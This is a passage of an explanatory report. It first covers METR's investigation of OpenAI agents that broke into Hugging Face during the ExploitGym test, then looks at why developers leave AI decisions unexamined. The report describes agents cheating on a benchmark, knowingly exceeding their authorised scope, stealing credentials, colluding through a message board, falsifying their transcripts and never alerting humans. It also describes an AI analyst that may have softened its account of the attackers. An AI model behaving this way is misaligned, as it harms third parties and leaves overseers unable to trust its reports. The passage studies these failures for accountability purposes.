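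The agents expected the scorer to reject these flags, so they did not submit them. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to confirm that each flag came from the specified vulnerability. An agent that had seen its calculated flag described itself as "poisoned", since the flag now appeared in its transcript. For days, agents looked for ways to make a break-in look legitimate or to tamper with the scoring. They turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked.

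The team also had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents wrote as they joined the attack during the busiest hour on 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
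| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting its own target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the first two reasons, so these counts don't show which mattered more. When the model picked one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for roughly 30%. The two are hard to separate, because an agent might seek another agent's run to learn about the scorer. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely.

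Some of what the agents wrote fits either reading. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and then coordinated much of the attack, wrote about finding hidden logs of earlier attempts at its task. In a summary that Platformer quotes, Cotra wrote that most of the attackers wanted information about the scorer, not answer keys. The 60% figure supports "most", but a large minority may have had other aims.

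An experiment could test whether the agents wanted to understand the scorer or to obtain other agents' solutions. Investigators could give agents a readable copy of the scorer's code while keeping the solutions secured at Hugging Face. Only agents that wanted the solutions should then attack it. The investigators could restart single agents from the point at which each one read about the attack, to avoid recreating the whole swarm. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access to it either. Nobody has therefore tested the conclusion about the scorer by changing the agents' situation, though it is a well-supported interpretation of the records.

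The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answer keys better would not have deterred agents that could already generate every flag. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Tasks that nobody could complete

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. This was unintended, since it is often hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability is usable. An agent given such a task could succeed only by cheating. While searching for a way to cheat, it often went to the software repository, where it might look for another version of the target and could find the other agents. The first message on the board was a request for help from an agent that had spent hours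 on its task and concluded that it was impossible.

But impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. If OpenAI had spread the tasks evenly over 20,000 agents, between 6,000 and 8,000 would have had an impossible one, but only about 1,200 used the board. Many of the others may never have found the board, or may have run on a less persistent model or with a smaller budget. Rerunning the test with only solvable tasks would show how much cheating remained.

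The agents' assumption about the scorer was also wrong. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. The agents had both of the problems distinguished earlier, false beliefs and bad choices. If OpenAI had told them how the scoring worked, they might have left Hugging Face alone, but they would probably still have cheated by submitting the calculated flag.

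### Joining an attack they had called out of scope

To find out whether the agents had mistakenly thought the attack was part of their task, the team ran an AI classifier over samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. It found strong evidence that agents often recognised the activity as unintended, and no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

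Such admissions are good evidence of a knowing violation, because the agents wrote them before or during the attack and had no obvious reason to invent them. The samples are too small to show what share of the 700 attackers had recognised the problem.

A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a restricted dataset to request access, and a fourth vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person). The agent that vetoed the email had found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. Ethical concerns affected its choices but did not stop it from taking part in the attack.

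A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

The agents may have joined partly out of deference to one another. Messages on the board were often written as assignments, and one researcher told the team that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations. An agent might therefore have treated a peer's message as an instruction. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the sample cited an assignment, so direct orders don't explain why most of them joined.

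A more general disposition to help other agents might explain more of the agents' behavior. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One agent with a large budget left was reluctant, but others urged it to go ahead, and it eventually called the sacrifice rational. The investigators would have needed to examine the training itself to find out whether it had encouraged this.

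### Altered and missing records

Agents falsified the record of some of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests. The agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, and the team found no sign that any agent had succeeded in rewriting earlier parts of its transcript.

A more ambitious alteration might have left no trace. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely because they would expect to find some attempts of intermediate sophistication, but found only small tests. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on searches that sometimes missed falsification. The first search for deception missed all of it, and a later one missed a case involving the agent that had founded the board.

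This problem is less likely to affect the conclusion about motive. The agents falsified records of what they had done, but a separate search found no evidence that they had manipulated their reasoning text to mislead the scorer. That text could still leave out influences on their behaviour, as the reasoning text of models often does in tests with planted hints.

Some activity was missing from the records. Agents also communicated through other channels, and when a container (the sealed environment in which an agent works) was reset, the transcript lost the agent's most recent actions. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it and could have deleted messages. The team saw only failed attempts to delete messages, but they did not have the transcripts from those last few days.

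### Analysis by a model that had taken part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, far more than three people could read in six days. The team therefore delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of which the team had to accept without checking.

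Sol overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and in another analysis it reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, another instance of the model suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too alarming, because other agents had approved the submission.

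The investigators also could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of scope, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged it to protect those agents. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have caught one.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The team partly checked the transcripts' coverage against OpenAI's records and read many of the board's messages themselves. But the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends heavily on Sol's judgement, and a sympathetic analyst would make it look more reassuring than it should. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and their own monitoring, which was still under way, had found nothing notable.

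Future investigators could measure this weakness by planting transcripts that contain known deception and counting how many the AI analyst catches. They could also ask another company's model to repeat the most important searches. Investigations on this scale realistically need AI analysts. Wijk and colleagues write that a similar investigation without them would have been completely infeasible in the time available, although they think a human given enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

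### OpenAI's control over the report

The agreement allowed the investigators to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. The private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used HPIM. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on their drafts.

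The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of four AI developers, includes a similar statement. Such statements give readers some protection against hidden cuts, but readers have to accept the investigators' judgement of what was important.

Several critics objected to how the investigation was arranged. Before the report appeared, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that AI companies should not assess their own conduct, and that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Two experts quoted in Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Some readers of the report said that nobody should call it independent,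 because OpenAI had set the scope, supplied the data and held a veto over the text, and could decline to invite the same investigators next time. These readers still mostly praised the investigators' work under those terms.

The investigators acknowledge much of this. METR took no payment apart from the credits, but it depends on good working relationships with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims and praise OpenAI for giving them access during its own investigation.

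The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI. They include the 1,200 agents that got round their isolation, the falsified transcripts, and the fact that no agent warned a human. OpenAI also handed over far more data than it had first offered, after the investigators showed that the early collection was incomplete. The critics' objection is stronger for the subjects that the agreement excluded. The report doesn't explain how HPIM came to behave this way, and OpenAI removed some information that might have helped readers guess.

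### METR's proposal for a full investigation

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder summarises the questions METR wants answered and the access it considers necessary. The investigation at OpenAI covered part of what METR proposed.

| What METR's proposal calls for | What the investigation at OpenAI had |
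|---|---|
| Which models acted, under what conditions and with what safeguards | Models and conditions, but not how well the safeguards worked |
| How the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded | Preliminary answers |
| Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour | Out of scope |
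| Whether the developer's planned repairs would deal with the root causes | Out of scope |
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
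| Searches of the training data | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a shorter first investigation can be useful because it gives the public basic facts sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted in advance that, as METR had openly said, this investigation would be brief and would not look for root causes.

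A root-cause stage would trace the use of the message board back to training. OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned boards in training from May onwards. Investigators could search the training records for runs in which an agent with an impossible task got help from a board and then received a reward. If there were many, training might have taught HPIM that looking for other agents leads to reward. For stronger evidence, OpenAI could train a version of the model without those runs and see whether it still joined such boards. METR calls this kind of experiment helpful for the most thorough investigations. It would be expensive, but it could also show whether removing similar runs from future training would be an effective repair.

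### What transport investigators can demand

Like the NTSB after the Tempe crash, the team at OpenAI depended on the company under investigation for the most important records. The team could compare part of the company's account with Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack.

The main difference is legal power. US law lets the NTSB subpoena witnesses and evidence, enter an accident site, and inspect a company's records and facilities. Companies that take part can supply expertise and propose findings, but the board decides the probable cause and publishes its own report. It has to protect trade secrets too, but it can disclose them when public safety requires it, after giving the company a chance to comment. A body with similar powers could have set the dates of the Hugging Face investigation, demanded the training records, and ordered OpenAI to preserve HPIM in a form that investigators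 could run safely.

Arnold and Llerena want the US government to create such a body for serious AI incidents, with authority to compel documents and testimony and the ability to work with outside experts such as METR. They acknowledge that the breach was less severe than a plane crash. Government investigators could have spent more than six days on this case, but even with legal powers they would still have faced transcripts too long to read and an analyst they could not fully trust.

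### Later inquiries

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as Wijk and colleagues, who had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. Other inquiries have focused on the company's conduct. A group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. IAPP reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions about the attack and its response, and asked for answers by 1 October. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September about the incident, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future cases.

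METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no comparable investigation of the attacks by Anthropic's models, but it does include reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. A 6 October article on the list argues that developers should protect the tools that record and monitor agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new ones.

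## Why developers leave decisions unexamined

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI because its agents had broken into another company. Most decisions by autonomous systems get no such scrutiny, and most don't need it. Leaving a decision unexamined is neglect only if examining it could have changed what the developers did next. Several researchers think such neglect is common, but they rely mainly on interviews, published documents and their own experience.

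### How rare the practice is

Dennis and Fisher write that formal verification is "not at all common" in the development of autonomous systems. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls model forensics "comparatively underinvested-in". Both judgements come from researchers who develop these methods and want others to use them more, and neither is supported by a count. A company that never attempts a formal proof may still replay its system's failures every day. Outsiders would seldom know, because definitive evidence about how commercial systems work inside is hard to get, as Fisher told Muehlhauser.

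Some companies do examine decisions. Three of the ten cases in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* draw on investigations in Anthropic's system cards. The essay also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to monitor the coding agents they use internally, which is how they would find incidents to investigate. After the fatal Tempe crash, Uber and Volvo both checked whether different software would have avoided it.

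Manufacturers also take the problem seriously, at least in their publications. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) lists explainability among seven main challenges for certifying systems that use machine learning. The group behind it included engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway company SNCF. Research on explaining software that controls physical equipment was scattered, at least in 2019, when *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel) described it as "only weakly linked". The researchers came from different fields and had no shared venue.

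Regulation makes a visible difference. Dennis and Fisher note that engineers use formal verification widely in aircraft, where regulators often require it.

### What practitioners use explanations for

The best-known interview study, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), found the same pattern in finance. It covered about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Regulations required financial companies to audit every model they used, and their data scientists saw explanations as a way to check that a model was sound. Elsewhere, executives sometimes promoted explanations to satisfy the organisation's AI principles, and the work could become a formality.

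The main users of explanations were the engineers who built the models. They used them to look for faults before deployment and seldom showed them to the people affected by the decisions. At one organisation, engineers trained a network to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers. Heatmaps showed that the network relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could review the heatmaps for one video, but they had no useful way to combine them across 100 million frames.

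Most of the organisations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they were probably more interested in the subject than average. The interviews also predate language-model agents and mostly concern models that score loans or flag content. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a more recent study of news recommendation, describes 22 interviews that Cools conducted at the BBC, mostly with technical staff. The BBC's policies called for transparency and explainability, but its teams interpreted and applied them differently.

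These studies suggest that engineers ask why when a model performs badly. They have less reason to ask when its results look good, so a dangerous rule can go unnoticed, as the asthma rule in the pneumonia project could have.

### What agent developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures safety disclosure for 30 widely used language-model agents, using public information available up to 31 December 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had a system card about the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

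Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six provided only a summary of their reasoning. A customer whose agent does something strange therefore often has little information for working out why.

An empty entry may mean that a company did the work and kept it private. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The entries also cover more than the reasons for decisions, including protective barriers and bug bounties. Anthropic's Claude Code had information for all eight entries, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information for one.

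The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. It used broader selection criteria, so comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure has improved.

Developers do sometimes ask why their systems make particular decisions. The charge of neglect is better supported if it means that they do so mainly to fix poor performance and publish little that would let anyone else check. How much they examine in private is unknown.

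### The belief that readable systems perform worse

Some developers never try to build a readable system because they expect it to be less accurate. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) reports that many practitioners hesitate to give up the accuracy of opaque models and prefer to construct explanations afterwards. It is well documented that developers believe this trade-off exists, but whether they are right depends on the task.

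Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that there is generally a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. She criticises a diagram from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. The diagram's axes have no units, and it is not based on data. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income.

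In a project to predict electrical failures across New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of three rules applies:

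- the person is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions.

CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of:

error rate + λ × number of rules

λ is how much accuracy the developers would give up to remove one rule. Suppose that a list of 12 rules is wrong 10% of the time and a list of 5 rules is wrong 14% of the time. With λ at 0.01, the error rate plus λ for each rule comes to 0.22 for the longer list and 0.19 for the shorter one, so the method picks the shorter list. With λ at 0.001, the totals are 0.112 and 0.145, so it picks the longer one. There can therefore be a trade-off between accuracy and brevity even among readable models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later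 work by Rudin and colleagues, accepts that very small models almost always lose some accuracy but finds no evidence that readable models in general do.

*XNNTab* (2025) partly supports her view. It presents a neural network designed to be readable and compares it with other methods on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1. Ordinary decision trees scored between 0.016 and 0.19 below the best opaque model on all seven. The new network scored within about 0.02 of the best opaque model on five datasets, slightly above it on one, and 0.064 below it on the other. Although these figures come from the network's own developers, they suggest that part of the gap comes from comparing old readable methods with new opaque ones.

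All these datasets are tables of numbers and categories. A drone has to interpret camera images, where Rudin concedes that neural networks have major advantages, although she thinks designers can still build in some readability. Delseny and colleagues state that easily readable linear models perform poorly on complex problems. For language models, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds only a weak and variable link between how well a model performs and how much its written reasoning reveals. In one small model the two rose together on mathematics, and in another they moved in opposite directions.

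A bank scoring loans has a poor excuse for never having tried a readable model, though a company building a drone has a much better one. But neither can use the trade-off between accuracy and readability to justify failing to keep records or rerun decisions, because those methods work on opaque systems and don't reduce accuracy.

### Skilled labour and computing time

Examining decisions takes people and machines that developers could use for other work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes model forensics as labour-intensive, and the analysis of the Hugging Face attack cost roughly $300 per transcript even though an AI model did most of the reading. Fisher calls formal verification "quite costly". Rudin writes that many organisations have no analysts trained to build readable models, because researchers now learn deep learning instead.

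Computing time is another documented obstacle. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Those that explicitly optimize for a small, simple model took significantly longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax".

More than half of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues asked about explanations favoured influence functions, the method Jia and colleagues used to find training cases that had worsened a prediction. Only one organisation, in insurance, had deployed them. It wanted to show drivers which past customers had most affected their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and often picked out extreme cases who resembled nobody else.

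Rudin replies that when the stakes are high, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Better algorithms also help. CORELS, for example, found its best rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute. Her first point is persuasive for society as a whole, but less so for a company that pays the analyst while others bear the harm.

### Task scores and release dates

A benchmark usually records whether an agent completed a task, so an agent that completed it for a bad reason still gets full marks, as it would have in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. If a team's success depends on such scores, finding out why its agent succeeded can only lower the team's standing.

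What developers publish fits this account. They released capability benchmark results for nine of the 30 agents in the 2025 index, but often published no safety evaluation for the same agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that a test of the underlying model may miss dangerous behaviour that comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory. This does not show that the scores cause the neglect. Companies may publish benchmark results because customers ask for them.

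Release pressure is another plausible reason, but there is even less direct evidence for it. An investigation can delay a launch while a competitor that skips it gains customers. The market is moving quickly, as 24 of the 30 agents in the index were released or substantially updated in 2024 and 2025. But no interview or document in these studies describes a team dropping an investigation to meet a deadline.

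*If we had a misalignment warning shot* answers the related objection that a racing company would never pay for expensive safety measures. An agent that sabotages research also slows the company down, so even a company that cares only about speed has a reason to check for sabotage. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders.

### Methods that can give false comfort

A developer might also avoid explanations out of caution, because some will be wrong. In one of Rudin's examples, a saliency map highlights the evidence in a picture of a dog for the label "Siberian husky". The map for the label "flute" looks almost the same. Someone who saw only the first map might think the network had recognised the dog for good reasons.

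People who use explanation tools make the problem worse. According to earlier research cited in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, data scientists often over-trust and misuse these tools. Bhatt and colleagues found that some organisations had experts check explanations before showing them to users, and generally treated the experts' judgement as the correct answer. But an expert who reads that a car brakes for shadows may reject the explanation as absurd even when it correctly describes a fault in the car.

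These weaknesses are well documented, and Bhatt and colleagues give them as a reason organisations kept explanations from the public. There is less evidence that they stop engineers from examining decisions internally. They would not justify leaving decisions unexamined, because an engineer can test a doubtful explanation by changing the shadow and running the network again.

### Trade secrets

Companies that sell predictions may lose money if customers can see how the predictions work, because a company has no obvious way to charge for a three-rule model that anyone can copy. Experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it if its owner published it. Companies also argue that people would manipulate a system whose rules they knew. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward genuine improvement, as when someone raises a credit score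 by becoming more creditworthy.

Explanations can also leak private information, a concern three organisations raised with Bhatt and colleagues. An outsider may be able to use explanations to reconstruct a model or learn about its training data.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from examining a decision. A company's own engineers still can, but they have less incentive to do so if nobody outside can find out that they didn't. OpenAI removed training details from the Hugging Face report, which shows that secrecy can limit an investigation even when the company invites it.

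### Records that could become evidence

A company that records why its system acted may later have to give that record to someone suing the company, so its lawyers could prefer that the record did not exist. Two cases show how companies handled such data after a crash.

The first involved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while a human remains responsible. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, George McGee's Model S hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. The Tahoe then struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

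According to the judge, quoted in CleanTechnica (2025), the two sides agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree and that McGee had pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, overriding the cruise control's 45 mph limit. They disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had temporarily disabled Autopilot's control of the car's speed. Settling this required knowing what the software was doing just before the crash.

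The car had saved a "collision snapshot". According to Electrek (2025), the plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, testified that the car sent it to Tesla within minutes, received an acknowledgement, and then "unlinked" its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. They hired a hacker, who found the data, marked for deletion, in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. FlowingData (2025), quoting the Washington Post, reports that he also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

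In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla blamed McGee alone and denied that the car was defective. Electrek (2026) reports that the company planned to appeal.

These facts don't establish a motive. The car unlinked its copy within minutes, before anyone could have planned a defence, so this looks like ordinary software behaviour after an upload. Tesla's later denial is harder to excuse, because the company had the data, but it could reflect either concealment or a careless search. The verdict doesn't establish a motive either, since the jury had to decide who was responsible for the crash.

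The case shows that a record can hurt a company in court and that denying that the record exists can fail. It isn't an example of a developer avoiding records, because Tesla did record the data. Records can also help the defence. The speed and the pressed accelerator supported Tesla's argument that the driver was to blame. That argument had worked in an earlier trial, described in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company.

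Such records seldom reach the public. Fortune (2025) notes that suits against Tesla over crashes often end in dismissal or settlement.

The second case involved a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers later found that the taxi tried to pull over because its software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. Cruise had the video and knew about the dragging by the next day, but left the dragging out of its written report to the federal regulator.

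California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars that month. A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but found no proof that staff had set out to deceive regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. This is stronger evidence of motive than in Tesla's case, but it concerns what Cruise disclosed, since its engineers did find out why the car moved.

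Both cases document a reluctance to disclose. The claim that developers also avoid recording or investigating reasons because they fear lawsuits is still a conjecture. It is reasonable, but a developer who acted on that fear would be unlikely to say so in writing.

### When nobody sees the whole system

One company may train a model, a second build an agent platform on it, and a third use the platform to answer customers. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, one of the products in the 2025 index, runs on OpenAI's models and lets business users set up their own agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot can't anticipate everything these users will do with an agent, and that the users can't inspect the model's behaviour.

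Suppose one of HubSpot's Breeze agents deletes half of a customer's sales records. The customer knows what it asked for, HubSpot knows how its software turned the request into a prompt, and OpenAI can examine the model. An investigator needs help from all three to run a proper counterfactual test. Each company can also reasonably suspect that another is at fault, and whichever one pays for the investigation may prove its own liability.

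The division of knowledge is documented, but its effect on behaviour is mostly inferred. Rudin describes a related conflict of interest in criminal justice, where a prisoner could serve extra years because someone mistyped an entry in a risk score, while the company that sold the score would lose nothing. If 1% of the entries for COMPAS's 130 factors were wrong, a defendant's form would have about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

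Nearly all the agents in the index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so carefully investigating one of these models could help the users of many products. It would not reveal faults in the software that each company adds.

### When skipping is reasonable

Examining a decision is worth the cost only if the answer might change something. If q is the chance that an investigation prevents a loss, L is the size of that loss, and C is the cost of investigating, a developer should go ahead when:

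q × L > C

Suppose an agent misfiles a document, and an investigation would cost $300 and have a 1% chance of preventing a $5,000 loss. The expected benefit is only $50, so the developer should restore the document and skip the investigation. When a mistake is easy to reverse, that is a good reason not to investigate, because it keeps the potential loss small.

Developers also leave decisions unexamined when the stakes are low. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) strongly criticises opaque models in high-stakes decisions, but points out that machine learning was developed for low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements. *Transparent AI* (2025) accepts opaque models for uses such as targeted advertising if the organisation monitors them.

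The strongest argument for leaving a decision unexamined is that the money may be better spent on something else. A team that can afford either a week investigating one odd landing or 10,000 simulated landings may prevent more accidents with the simulations, because they cover situations nobody has seen yet and don't depend on anyone correctly guessing why the system landed as it did.

These arguments depend on estimates that can be wrong. If the fault behind the misfiled document is in an agent that a thousand companies use, L rises to $5 million and the expected benefit to $50,000. The stakes can also change while the system stays the same. On most days, an error in an air-quality forecast would do little harm. But Rudin describes a model from the company BreezoMeter, used by Google during the California wildfires of 2018, that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models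 rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars.

A developer who decides not to investigate can still keep the transcript and a snapshot of the files. Storage is usually cheap compared with an analyst's time, and keeping these records lets the developer investigate later if the same thing happens again.

### Changing the incentives

Triage would do the most to reduce labour costs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes that a monitor flag suspicious runs and that only the most suspicious go to human or AI investigators. This works only if false alarms are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 deserve investigation, and the monitor catches 9 of those. If it also flags 1% of the harmless runs, investigators receive about 1,009 cases a day, which cost about $300,000 at $300 each. If it flags only 0.01% of the harmless runs, they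 receive about 19 cases, which cost $5,700. The company should also examine a few randomly chosen unflagged runs to learn what the monitor misses.

Other obstacles call for different measures, each with a drawback.

| Obstacle | Possible change | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that readable systems perform worse | Require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task, as Rudin proposes | A seller may make only a half-hearted attempt at the readable model |
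| Success measured by task scores | Have benchmarks check how an agent reached its result, and publish both scores | Someone has to read the transcripts, and agents may learn to make them look good |
| Release pressure | Require an explanation of every serious incident before release | Staff may classify fewer incidents as serious |
| Methods that give false comfort | Test each method on systems with known, planted faults | A method may still miss faults that arise naturally |
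| Trade secrets | Give investigators confidential access | The public has to trust the investigators |

Rudin also suggests a stronger rule, under which nobody could use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performed equally well. She warns that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

Protected reporting could address developers' fear of lawsuits, and American aviation offers two models. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them. US law also keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although the factual records behind them remain available. A similar rule for autonomous systems could protect a developer's analysis of why its system failed. It should not protect the raw data, because the families in the Tesla case would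 then have lost the snapshot as well.

Buyers can deal with split responsibility before anything goes wrong. A hospital or an airline could refuse to buy an agent unless the contract guarantees complete logs, a minimum storage period, and the supplier's help in rerunning a disputed decision on the original model version. The supplier would need the same promises from whoever trained the model. A small business has little power to demand this from a large AI company, but governments and insurers could make such terms standard, as financial regulators did with model audits.
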